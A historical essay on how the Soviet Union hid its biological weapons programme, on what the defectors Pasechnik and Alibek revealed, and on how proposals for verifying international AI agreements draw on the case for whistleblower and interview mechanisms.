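# The Pasechnik and Alibek Defections and Their Use in AI Verification Proposals

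## How the Soviet Union hid a banned weapons programme

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek were senior scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992. He had been deputy head of Biopreparat, the organisation that Pasechnik's institute belonged to. The two men gave Western governments their first senior-level account of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and broke a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to write. Researchers designing ways to verify future AI agreements now cite the case because it suggests that insiders can expose violations that outside monitoring misses. How well the case supports that idea depends largely on how the programme stayed hidden and how much outsiders already suspected.

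### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they already have. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the BWC was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it.

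Whether an activity breaks the ban depends largely on its purpose. Anthrax bacteria and industrial fermenters have lawful uses, and the treaty lets a state keep pathogens in types and quantities that it can justify for protective or other peaceful work. A military laboratory, for example, may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty does not list research among the banned activities. Britain's original draft would have banned weapons research and provided for verification, meaning checks on compliance, but American and Soviet negotiators took both out of the final text.

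Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to consult one another when a problem arises, and any of them can ask the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto, to investigate a suspected breach. Nobody had the right to inspect a laboratory, and negotiations to add inspections failed in 2001. A government with suspicions had to rely on émigrés, spies and national technical means, the diplomats' term for satellites, signals interception and similar remote monitoring.

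### A civilian half and a military half

According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet military work on biological weapons began in the late 1920s but had stalled by the late 1960s. The generals had nuclear weapons and saw less need for anything else, and decades of state support for the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, had crippled Soviet biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, then persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Several of his former colleagues thought he cared little for weapons and wanted money and influence within Soviet science. He is quoted as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. The leadership approved the new programme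 by 1971, before it signed the treaty.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat. The government and the Communist Party decreed its creation in 1973, and the state agency for the microbiological industry formally set it up in April 1974. It looked like a pharmaceutical enterprise, and in part it was one. By the late 1980s it had some 40 facilities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Its main institutes included one for bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and a virus institute, later called Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia. About 15 per cent of the institutes' work was civilian, which gave staff a cover story.

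The 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Smithson describes this arrangement in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), drawing on visits to 16 Soviet weapons facilities and interviews with more than 100 of their scientists. The directorate also coordinated Biopreparat's work with the ministry's own institutes, including those at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the ministry ran an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Other ministries had smaller roles. The agriculture ministry developed diseases of crops and livestock, and the health ministry looked for promising pathogens. Each kept its weapons work in separate offices.

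The split limited what anyone on the civilian side could give away. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on biological weapons, though they picked up some information from military scientists while working or relaxing with them. Every official document on the offensive programme from the period of that decision was still secret when Zilinskas wrote, and most of what historians know comes from people who worked at Biopreparat.

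The factories provided another kind of cover. Builders began work on the Berdsk Chemical Factory, near Novosibirsk, in 1957, and a 1958 decree led to a second plant at Omutninsk. Both made ordinary microbiological products and could switch to weapons agents in wartime. Biopreparat took them over in 1974. The plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was larger. One of its buildings held ten four-storey fermenters, each with a capacity of 20,000 litres, and Smithson puts its potential output at 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Some agents do not keep (liquid smallpox lasted six to twelve months in a refrigerated bunker), so the ability to start production quickly mattered as well as the stockpile. A standby factory is also easier to explain to a visitor than a stockpile.

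### What the staff knew

Compartmentalisation, the practice of limiting what each participant knows, began on a scientist's first day. Smithson describes recruits from the best universities who accepted what sounded like ordinary research jobs, studying what makes a bacterium or virus dangerous. Their employers told them not to talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, which they found odd. Those who advanced were told that the work would help defend the country against an aggressive American programme. Scientists with a higher clearance learned that it was offensive, and those above them learned details of particular weapons and some of the links between projects. One scientist threw up within minutes of learning that the work was for weapons. People signed secrecy agreements at every stage, and few ever knew everything their own institute did. At Vector, about 30 of 4,200 employees were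 cleared to know that the work was offensive.

Scientists with clearance could guess what the work was for without knowing that there was a treaty violation to report. Igor Domaradskij, who helped to direct Biopreparat's research, later scoffed that only an infant could have failed to understand its purpose. But Biopreparat scientists claimed afterwards that nobody had told them about the BWC, and *Pravda* announced that the treaty had come into force without printing the articles that set out the ban. The KGB, the state security service, also gave the scientists a justification. Every former weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg interviewed had been told at KGB briefings that the United States was running an offensive programme, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them, since the United States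 had run such a programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969.

Staff who objected had nowhere to take their objections. Many lived in remote closed cities that Soviet maps left out, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. KGB officers worked inside each institute. Censors read everything before publication, the parliament approved whatever the Party proposed, and special courts dealt with legal matters involving the weapons sites. Objectors also stood to lose good pay, access to well-stocked Party shops and holidays in special resorts.

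Estimates of how many people worked in this system vary, partly because they count different groups. The usual figure for Biopreparat, 30,000 to 40,000, covers its whole workforce, including people who made ordinary medicines. Smithson estimates that the weapons programme employed roughly 30,000 people at Biopreparat, about 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and about 10,000 at the agriculture ministry. Those groups add up to 55,000, while Smithson's total for the programme across all ministries is about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. A figure of over 50,000 also appears in the literature on AI verification; it is too high for Biopreparat alone and makes sense only as a count of the wider programme. Smithson's numbers rely heavily on Alibek's 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the country made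 or could make, so the headcounts are probably best treated as rough estimates.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Starting in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Most of them lived and worked just south of a military microbiology institute known as Compound 19.

The news reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects declassified files that show how cautious the first assessments were. In October 1979 the CIA thought it had too little evidence to blame an unlawful weapons store. In 1980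 its analysts called the case for an accident with a weapons agent circumstantial but compelling.

Anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock, and Soviet officials said people had fallen ill after eating or handling infected animals. They later added that badly sterilised bone meal had infected the cattle. In 1988 two Soviet physicians toured the United States and reported 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, with 64 deaths.

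Some very good scientists found the bad-meat explanation believable. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, explained why in a Statecraft interview, *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. That fit bad meat, which can sit in a refrigerator and go on infecting people, better than a cloud of spores, which passes in hours. The intelligence came mostly from doctors repeating what other doctors had told them, and an American physicist who was living in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies also hurt their credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators later found unsubstantiated.

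Meselson now recalls having had no firm belief either way and wanting above all to visit the city, but his public statements at the time were stronger. Wampler and Blanton quote him in 1988 calling the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He was not the only scientist to find the Soviet account credible, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, returned from Moscow in October 1986 and wrote in a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979* (1986), that the account was "very likely to be true". Lederberg added that this did not ease American concerns about secret weapons work. He wanted Washington to pursue those concerns but stop treating the epidemic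 as important evidence of such work.

In the months after Pasechnik's defection, Soviet officials were deciding whether to keep lying, according to internal papers that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. A memorandum of December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep giving natural causes as the explanation. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the country's claims never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day.

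Meselson reached Sverdlovsk only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team used gravestones, pathologists' notes, door-to-door interviews by the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) gives the probable daytime locations of 66 patients during the first week of April. Sixty were within a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Five patients from outside the area had attended army reserve classes at the base next door. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday. Six villages where livestock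 had died lay further out on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Autopsy material showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Half-forgotten studies from the 1950s explained why cases had appeared over six weeks, as they indicated that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. Former participants in the programme later traced the leak to a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

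Even this did not quite prove a breach of the treaty, because a laboratory doing permitted defensive research could also have leaked anthrax. The amount released therefore mattered. Meselson thought that between a few milligrams and a gram had escaped, which was small enough to be consistent with defensive research. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to ten kilograms, and Smithson gives about 100 grams. Alibek said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale, which the wind data could not have shown.

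### What satellites could see

Smithson also traces what Western intelligence could observe of the programme before the defections. The test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island should have been easy to identify because it had no civilian work as cover. German wartime files pointed to it, and aerial images from 1957 showed buildings and security consistent with a military site. Yet American analysts in 1965 declined to classify it as a biological test site. Its test grids looked small and ill-defined compared with those at the Soviet chemical proving ground and the American ranges they knew, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on an island three miles away. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it only as a candidate.

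Biopreparat's sites were harder to identify from photographs. At Stepnogorsk an analyst could pick out the bunkers, but the outside of the other buildings didn't reveal the production lines or laboratories. A photograph can show a fence, a loading bay or a large ventilation plant, but not which organism is in the fermenter or whether the product is meant for a vaccine or a warhead. Smithson thinks that even going inside barely makes the distinction easier. Analysts also had to find the right buildings first, in a country of more than eight million square miles with a large, legitimate microbiological industry.

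Western expectations also helped hide the programme. In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. British and American officials continued to assume that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. During the 1980s other analysts, drawing partly on Soviet scientific journals, came to believe that the Soviet Union was trying to engineer new pathogens, and they identified at least seven military facilities. Their estimates persuaded few people. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said they "went beyond the evidence too many times". The Defense Intelligence Agency argued publicly in 1986 that the Soviet effort was larger than any defensive purpose could justify. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of those years understated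 the problem.

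## What the two defectors disclosed and what governments did with it

### Pasechnik and the Leningrad institute

In 1975 the Soviet authorities offered Vladimir Pasechnik, then 38, an institute of his own in Leningrad, his home city. He spent about five years fighting for staff, equipment and premises, and the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations began serious work only in 1980. Because it was in the middle of the city, its scientists used harmless vaccine strains and left the dangerous ones to Obolensk and Koltsovo. They designed processing equipment for the rest of the network and studied how a cruise missile might deliver biological agents.

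In his first interview, published in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), Pasechnik said that he worked out the institute's purpose from top-secret documents that reached his desk, and that nobody had told him directly. He learned that the work broke a treaty only after he had left the country. He said he was motivated by "disgust" with the work, which by then included a strain of plague meant to resist antibiotics, and that he wanted to help stop the programme.

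In October 1989 a French company invited Pasechnik to Paris, and Ken Alibek, his superior at Biopreparat, approved the trip. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, and within hours British intelligence had checked his identity and flown him to England, where officials debriefed him for several years. Urban wrote that Pasechnik defected on a business trip to Britain, but Alibek's recollection of the French invitation supports the Paris version.

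Pasechnik was the first Biopreparat scientist to defect in the organisation's fifteen years. Alibek and Handelman (1999) recount in *Biohazard* that at a meeting a few weeks after he defected, one manager proposed killing him and a KGB colonel quietly ended the discussion. The group decided instead to destroy everything related to weapons at the Leningrad institute, which was civilian only in name, and make it actually civilian. They took some comfort in the fact that Pasechnik had worked on research and had little to do with production. Much of what he could tell the British about production would be hearsay, though he could still tell them what Biopreparat was for.

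### Alibek and the view from headquarters

Alibek had access to far more of the programme than Pasechnik did. He was a colonel who had trained as an army doctor, and he became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988. He reviewed its budget with the state planners, inspected its institutes and attended meetings at army headquarters. He also ran the preparations for deceiving foreign inspectors and sat on a foreign ministry commission that answered American complaints about treaty violations. The diplomats who chaired the commission had no official knowledge of the programme, though Alibek thought many of them had guessed that it existed.

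Alibek's reasons for leaving built up over several years. He had believed that the United States had a secret programme. In 1990 he asked the KGB and military intelligence for details, and they gave him a list of old sites he already knew about. In December 1991 he toured four American facilities with a Soviet delegation and found the former weapons buildings derelict. He told Frontline, in the interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, that the general in charge of the 15th Directorate had threatened to fire his subordinates on the trip if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that there was none. He resigned from the army in January 1992 and from his other posts in February.

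Alibek also had personal reasons for leaving. Officials in newly independent Kazakhstan, where he came from, offered to make him a major general if he would run a "medical-biological directorate". He took this to mean weapons and refused, and one of them threatened him. A friend in the KGB then told him he would never get permission to leave Russia with his family. Through a Russian businesswoman in New York, Alibek contacted a Pentagon official he had met on the December tour. When he visited New York in September 1992, the Americans wanted him to stay and send for his family later. He went home instead and flew out that autumn with his wife and three children, helped by people he has never named.

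For about a year, officials from the intelligence agencies and several government departments questioned Alibek nearly every weekday in an office in Virginia. They asked which stockpiles and laboratories no longer existed. They were less interested in what the weapons could do, which frustrated him.

### How officials checked the testimony

David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that by the mid-1980s, before Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments had an impressive catalogue of information pointing to an offensive programme. Kelly was a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in all the later inspection visits in the Soviet Union, Russia, the United States and Britain. In his account, this earlier intelligence was not credible enough to persuade senior politicians, but Pasechnik's testimony was. The earlier intelligence also helped officials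 judge whether Pasechnik was reliable.

Alibek then provided a second account. The two men had not seen each other since 1989, and Alibek had been on the Soviet side of the Western inquiries that Pasechnik prompted. Kelly found Alibek's information of considerable value and thought he had a better overview of Biopreparat than Pasechnik did. Christopher Davis, who had led the British group on the first visits, writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that after Alibek's arrival the British and American governments were certain enough to challenge the new Russian government openly.

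Pasechnik and Alibek were not fully independent witnesses, however. Both had worked in Biopreparat, on the civilian side of the programme, so their knowledge had the same gaps. According to Zilinskas's 2006 article, the larger military part of the programme remained unknown, at least in public sources. Their agreement was therefore good evidence about Biopreparat but much weaker evidence about the Ministry of Defence laboratories.

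Some of Alibek's claims are also disputed. His memoir opens with a 1988 meeting at which, he says, army planners asked him how quickly Biopreparat could fill SS-18 intercontinental missiles with anthrax. The historian Milton Leitenberg says that Alibek did not mention such a weapon in his debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe it existed. Davis partly supports Alibek. He wrote that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985, but he said only that the SS-11 and SS-18 "have been mentioned" as the type of missile.

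Other doubts concern Alibek's second career as an adviser on bioterrorism. The Los Angeles Times (2007) examined his public statements and business interests, which included a plan to sell drugs to the US government's emergency stockpile. Philip Russell, a retired army general and medical researcher, told the paper that Alibek was solid on anthrax production but "more fanciful than precise" on some other matters, where he was repeating what others had told him. Alibek replied that his purpose was scientific, to raise awareness of the threat.

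Russell's distinction seems a sensible way to read Alibek generally. Alibek's account of how Biopreparat worked draws on his own job, and other evidence supports much of it. He is less reliable on matters outside that job. For instance, he told Frontline that Russia kept its military laboratories closed because weapons work continued there, but then said nobody could know what the laboratories were capable of without seeing inside.

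### The private protests of 1990

Neither government made public what Pasechnik had said. President George H. W. Bush did not raise it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December 1989. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, saying they had information about a large secret programme. Alibek's memoir dates the protest to late 1989, but the notes a Soviet deputy foreign minister took when he received it, which Hoffman published, are better evidence of the date.

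Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, wrote to Gorbachev about the programme the next day. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes from it that Soviet officials were lying to each other and their president as well as to foreigners. How much Gorbachev already knew is uncertain. Alibek lists him among four leaders who were fully informed, but Hoffman finds his role before that date unclear.

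Some insiders wanted to cut the programme back. Alibek says Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, argued after Pasechnik's defection for closing the production lines, since the secret was out and the Soviet Union would have to let visitors in. Alibek agreed, though not yet on principle. He reasoned that research could continue and production could restart within a few months if necessary. He drafted a decree for Gorbachev ending Biopreparat's offensive role. It came back approved on 5 May 1990 with an added paragraph requiring Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for further production. Alibek used the first part to have a test chamber at Stepnogorsk destroyed, while a colleague was authorising railway wagons for mobile production plants.

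The official line to the West did not change. Biopreparat wrote most of the reply to the protest, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, to sign. Karpov read it and told him, "I know that none of what's written here is true." The reply offered visits to biological sites on both sides. Its drafters doubted that this would be accepted, because the Americans would have to open their own laboratories.

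James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, three days after the protest. They were on their way to a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed the military's virus institute. Baker gave him a paper on what the United States knew, and Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so but would check. Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Alibek believed that the military had hidden the program from Shevardnadze. That may have been true earlier, but Hoffman's documents show that he was taking part in the concealment by 1990.

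### The visits of January 1991

The two sides spent months negotiating the first visits, including the length of each visit, the vaccinations required and the use of recording equipment. Kelly thought the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. They had started earlier. By 1988, according to Alibek, Biopreparat had a manual of questions that inspectors might ask, with answers for the staff to memorise.

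A joint team of about fifteen people visited four Biopreparat institutes: Lyubuchany (near Chekhov), Obolensk, Koltsovo and Pasechnik's own in Leningrad. Kelly says the sites were chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. Alibek says he and his colleagues decided which ones they could sacrifice. Since the two governments agreed on the list, both accounts may be partly right. The defence ministry refused to open any of its laboratories.

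Alibek hosted the visitors and had instructions to waste their time, so the bus drove slowly, institute directors gave long speeches, and staff served large lunches with vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, the director warned the visitors that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine, which made them hesitate. They did not know that quarantine was unnecessary because Alibek had ordered the whole site disinfected that weekend. Kelly wrote that the grounds for quarantine were spurious.

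Davis also asked to see a large building at Obolensk that contained a chamber for testing explosive devices. The guide could not find the key to one room, and then said the light bulb no longer worked. When Davis took out a torch, the guide tried to grab it from him. Davis eventually lit the room and saw dents in the walls that looked like explosive damage. The guide said that builders had made them with hammers while fitting the door. He had forgotten the prepared answer that the institute used explosives to study defence against germ aerosols.

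Technical staff at Koltsovo admitted to working on smallpox, which international rules did not allow them to keep there, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents, argued with their hosts over whether they could take samples, and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

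Knowing what to look for helped the inspectors a great deal, because almost everything they saw had a possible civilian use. Kelly writes that, without honest declarations from the hosts, they could judge an explanation only against intelligence. Alibek's later testimony about the deception filled in some of what the team could not prove on the spot.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral inspections

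Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in April 1992 that the country had run an offensive programme, and ordered it to stop. Kelly thinks the visits encouraged the admission. But by August another defector, whom Kelly does not name, had reported that banned work was still under way and involved the Leningrad institute. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban obtained a copy of the letter. When he asked Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, about Biopreparat, Berdennikov admitted the ministry did not really know what was happening there.

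Urban's article in *The Spectator* of 23 January 1993 was also the first in the British press to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected. Zilinskas's 2006 article dates the first naming to 1994, citing a newspaper report that came after Urban's.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, usually known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three governments set up working groups on subjects such as past programmes and the conversion of factories. The inspections began badly. In November a Russian commission of inquiry spent four days investigating the Leningrad institute. British and American officials were there to observe, but they asked the questions themselves while the commissioners watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on.

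British and American teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At the first three they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for munitions-filling lines. But each round covered only four sites, and the parties defined a site by its legal boundaries. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the location, and the Russians would let the teams into those only if the teams gave up visits elsewhere.

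Russia also insisted on reciprocity, meaning equal rights to inspect the other side. Kelly thought this demand began to erode British and American confidence in the process because it drew attention away from Russia. He accepted, though, that it was hard to avoid and had kept the visits going. The British and Americans wanted something like a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site they suspected, and the suspicion was mostly of Russia. In early 1994 Russian teams visited a US government animal disease centre, a British vaccine firm and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the visitors in.

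The two sides then argued over procedure. New rules limited each visit to two days and required agreement on its objectives beforehand. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their former programmes in April 1994. Russia gave its account in October, but it fell well short of what they expected. Military laboratories were the main obstacle, and Russia also wanted to discuss access to American and British facilities in other countries. The last meeting took place in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister sent a letter, which the United States never answered.

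No Western inspector had entered a Russian military biological laboratory under the agreement. The visits had confirmed what Pasechnik said about the sites the teams saw and led to the dismantling of some equipment, but Kelly thought they had not produced a "smoking gun". Russian officials also became less candid. Alibek and Handelman quote Berdennikov telling a treaty conference in November 1996 that Russia had never developed or stored biological weapons, and Zilinskas notes that under Vladimir Putin officials have called the Soviet programme purely defensive.

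### The protocol that failed in 2001

While the trilateral process was failing, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. Under the draft, states would have declared their relevant facilities and accepted visits to them. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspected site. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, note that the draft's American critics were well known, but few governments had expected Washington to reject the negotiating format as well. Kelly believed that anger over the 1994 visits, first at Pfizer and later at the industry's trade association, had contributed to the decision.

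The matter came up again that winter at a conference to review the treaty. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state, attacked "flawed texts" and accused several states by name of having weapons programmes (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). With less than two hours left on the final day, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year without agreeing a declaration.

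American officials argued that the protocol would burden compliant states without exposing violators, which would not declare the relevant sites. The Soviet case partly supports this argument. Routine visits are based on a state's own declarations, and Moscow had denied having a programme. An investigation can include undeclared sites, but inspectors need to know where to look, and in 1991 the visitors knew largely because of Pasechnik. Kelly doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons.

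He still saw value in inspections. He thought covert cheating was easy because the treaty had no verification procedures, and he wanted better rules for "managed access", under which a host protects genuine secrets while letting inspectors check what they came to check. He thought such rules would work only if the host cooperated a good deal, and that in Russia's case only a full account of past and present work would settle the question. He expected Western governments to press for that account only if they had convincing new intelligence.

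## How AI verification proposals cite the case and provide for insiders

### The lesson drawn from Biopreparat

Kelly concluded from the Russian visits that inspectors need either an honest host or good intelligence. The main AI paper to discuss the Soviet programme, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), compares five international security agreements to find lessons for AI agreements. It names both Pasechnik and Alibek, and says the programme went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention because the Convention had no robust verification and relied on states to report on themselves. It draws a simpler lesson than Kelly did, concluding that AI agreements will need methods such as on-site inspections, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring.

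The case shows that a very large violation went undetected under a treaty without inspectors, but not that inspectors would have found it. The team that toured four institutes in January 1991 had Pasechnik's information and still left without proof. Two other passages in the same paper cast doubt on what inspectors can find unaided. One quotes an American ambassador, who objected in 2001 that the proposed BWC protocol would let a violator hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". The other concerns Iran, which was subject to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards.

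Inspections might still have changed what Soviet officials thought they could get away with. According to Alibek, after Pasechnik defected, the head of the KGB wanted to close the production lines, partly because foreign visitors would be coming. So the conclusion that AI agreements need verification may well be right, but the Soviet and Iranian cases suggest that inspectors also need someone to tell them where to look. Wasil and colleagues do not include whistleblowers among their suggested methods.

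Few other works on AI agreements seem to mention Biopreparat or the defectors. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, refers to alleged breaches of the BWC and to Yeltsin's admission, but focuses mainly on how treaties end. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws its lessons from nuclear weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists the BWC among treaties with third-party verification mechanisms, although the BWC has none. The most detailed plans for protecting AI whistleblowers do not use the two men as examples either, although the plans address many of the same problems.

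### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how insiders could help. It calls the party being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both. The Verifier has to establish that the Prover has described its declared AI work truthfully and has no undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre.

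Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could set these three up fairly quickly because they need no new technology, whereas the hardware layers still have unsolved technical problems. Insiders could also reveal attempts to tamper with the hardware. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the human layers would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more confident, calling whistleblower programmes and interviews well precedented and likely to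 be effective.

Pasechnik and Alibek are precedents more for the intelligence layer than for the whistleblower layer. Both dealt secretly with a foreign government, whereas the Prover would agree to this plan's whistleblower programme in advance and help run it.

Whistleblowers first need a way to contact the Verifier, but a state might block or alter their messages as well as punish them. Encrypted internet connections don't protect people whose computers the state has tampered with, or who work in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the Verifier has secured, perhaps near their offices. All visits would last the same time so that whistleblowers wouldn't stand out. Some companies in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees, so the Prover might send only the most relevant ones. The Verifier could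 check their identities against publication records and social media, and see whether they knew what someone in their job should know.

Pasechnik defected while abroad, but only a few trusted people at Biopreparat could travel. Regular appointments with foreign inspectors would have given many more people a chance to talk, provided that Moscow agreed to them and the inspectors knew which institutes to ask about. Baker and colleagues do not apply this idea to the Soviet Union.

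During a visit, an employee could privately check the Prover's declarations. The Prover would load information onto a personal computer, such as training code or a record of how it had divided computing power between projects. Representatives of both sides would supervise without seeing the screen. The Verifier would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files, to confirm that the Prover had made the same claims elsewhere. An employee who had never suspected a violation might notice that a declaration did not match their own work.

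This might have been the most useful feature in the Soviet case. In 1991, staff at Pasechnik's former institute told visitors that its milling machines were for grinding salt. Pasechnik learned of the treaty violation only after he had left, but he would not have needed to know the law to recognise that this explanation was false. Someone who knew only one harmless-looking part of a project would have been less able to contradict such claims. Baker and colleagues accept that a state with strict enough compartmentalisation and loyal enough staff might get every accomplice to lie.

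The Prover would also want to protect its secrets, and no government would knowingly agree to the kind of questioning Alibek went through. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees could disclose, such as a general description of a suspected violation and enough information to investigate it. Employees could not simply hand over models, data or code. The parties could also agree on the questions the Verifier may ask, so that the Prover could learn from its staff if the Verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

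The plan would encourage people to come forward through training, a workplace culture that supports whistleblowing, financial rewards, and asylum or refugee status. Money may not be the main motive. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers it examined had reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons, often along with other reasons. Only 13 per cent reported anonymously, but the sample came from public lists of notable cases, which probably miss many people who stayed anonymous. Four of the 30 received death threats, so protection could matter even to someone who wants no payment.

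Interviews are meant to catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. Staff can agree on a false story but may struggle to tell it convincingly. The 1991 visits provide two examples, though Baker and colleagues do not cite them. Staff at Koltsovo gave conflicting answers about smallpox, and the guide at Obolensk forgot his prepared explanation. Inspectors should expect a violator to rehearse, as Biopreparat did, but its staff still made mistakes that showed the visitors what to question further.

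### Article X of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe, has drafted treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest AI training runs, monitor large groups of chips and restrict some research. Article X of the draft covers intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

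The article protects anyone with material information who, in good faith, gives credible evidence of an actual, attempted or planned violation. It lists employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, and also protects relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Whistleblowers can report to the coalition or to any member state. An American researcher could therefore report a secret American project to Beijing and be protected under the treaty, at least formally.

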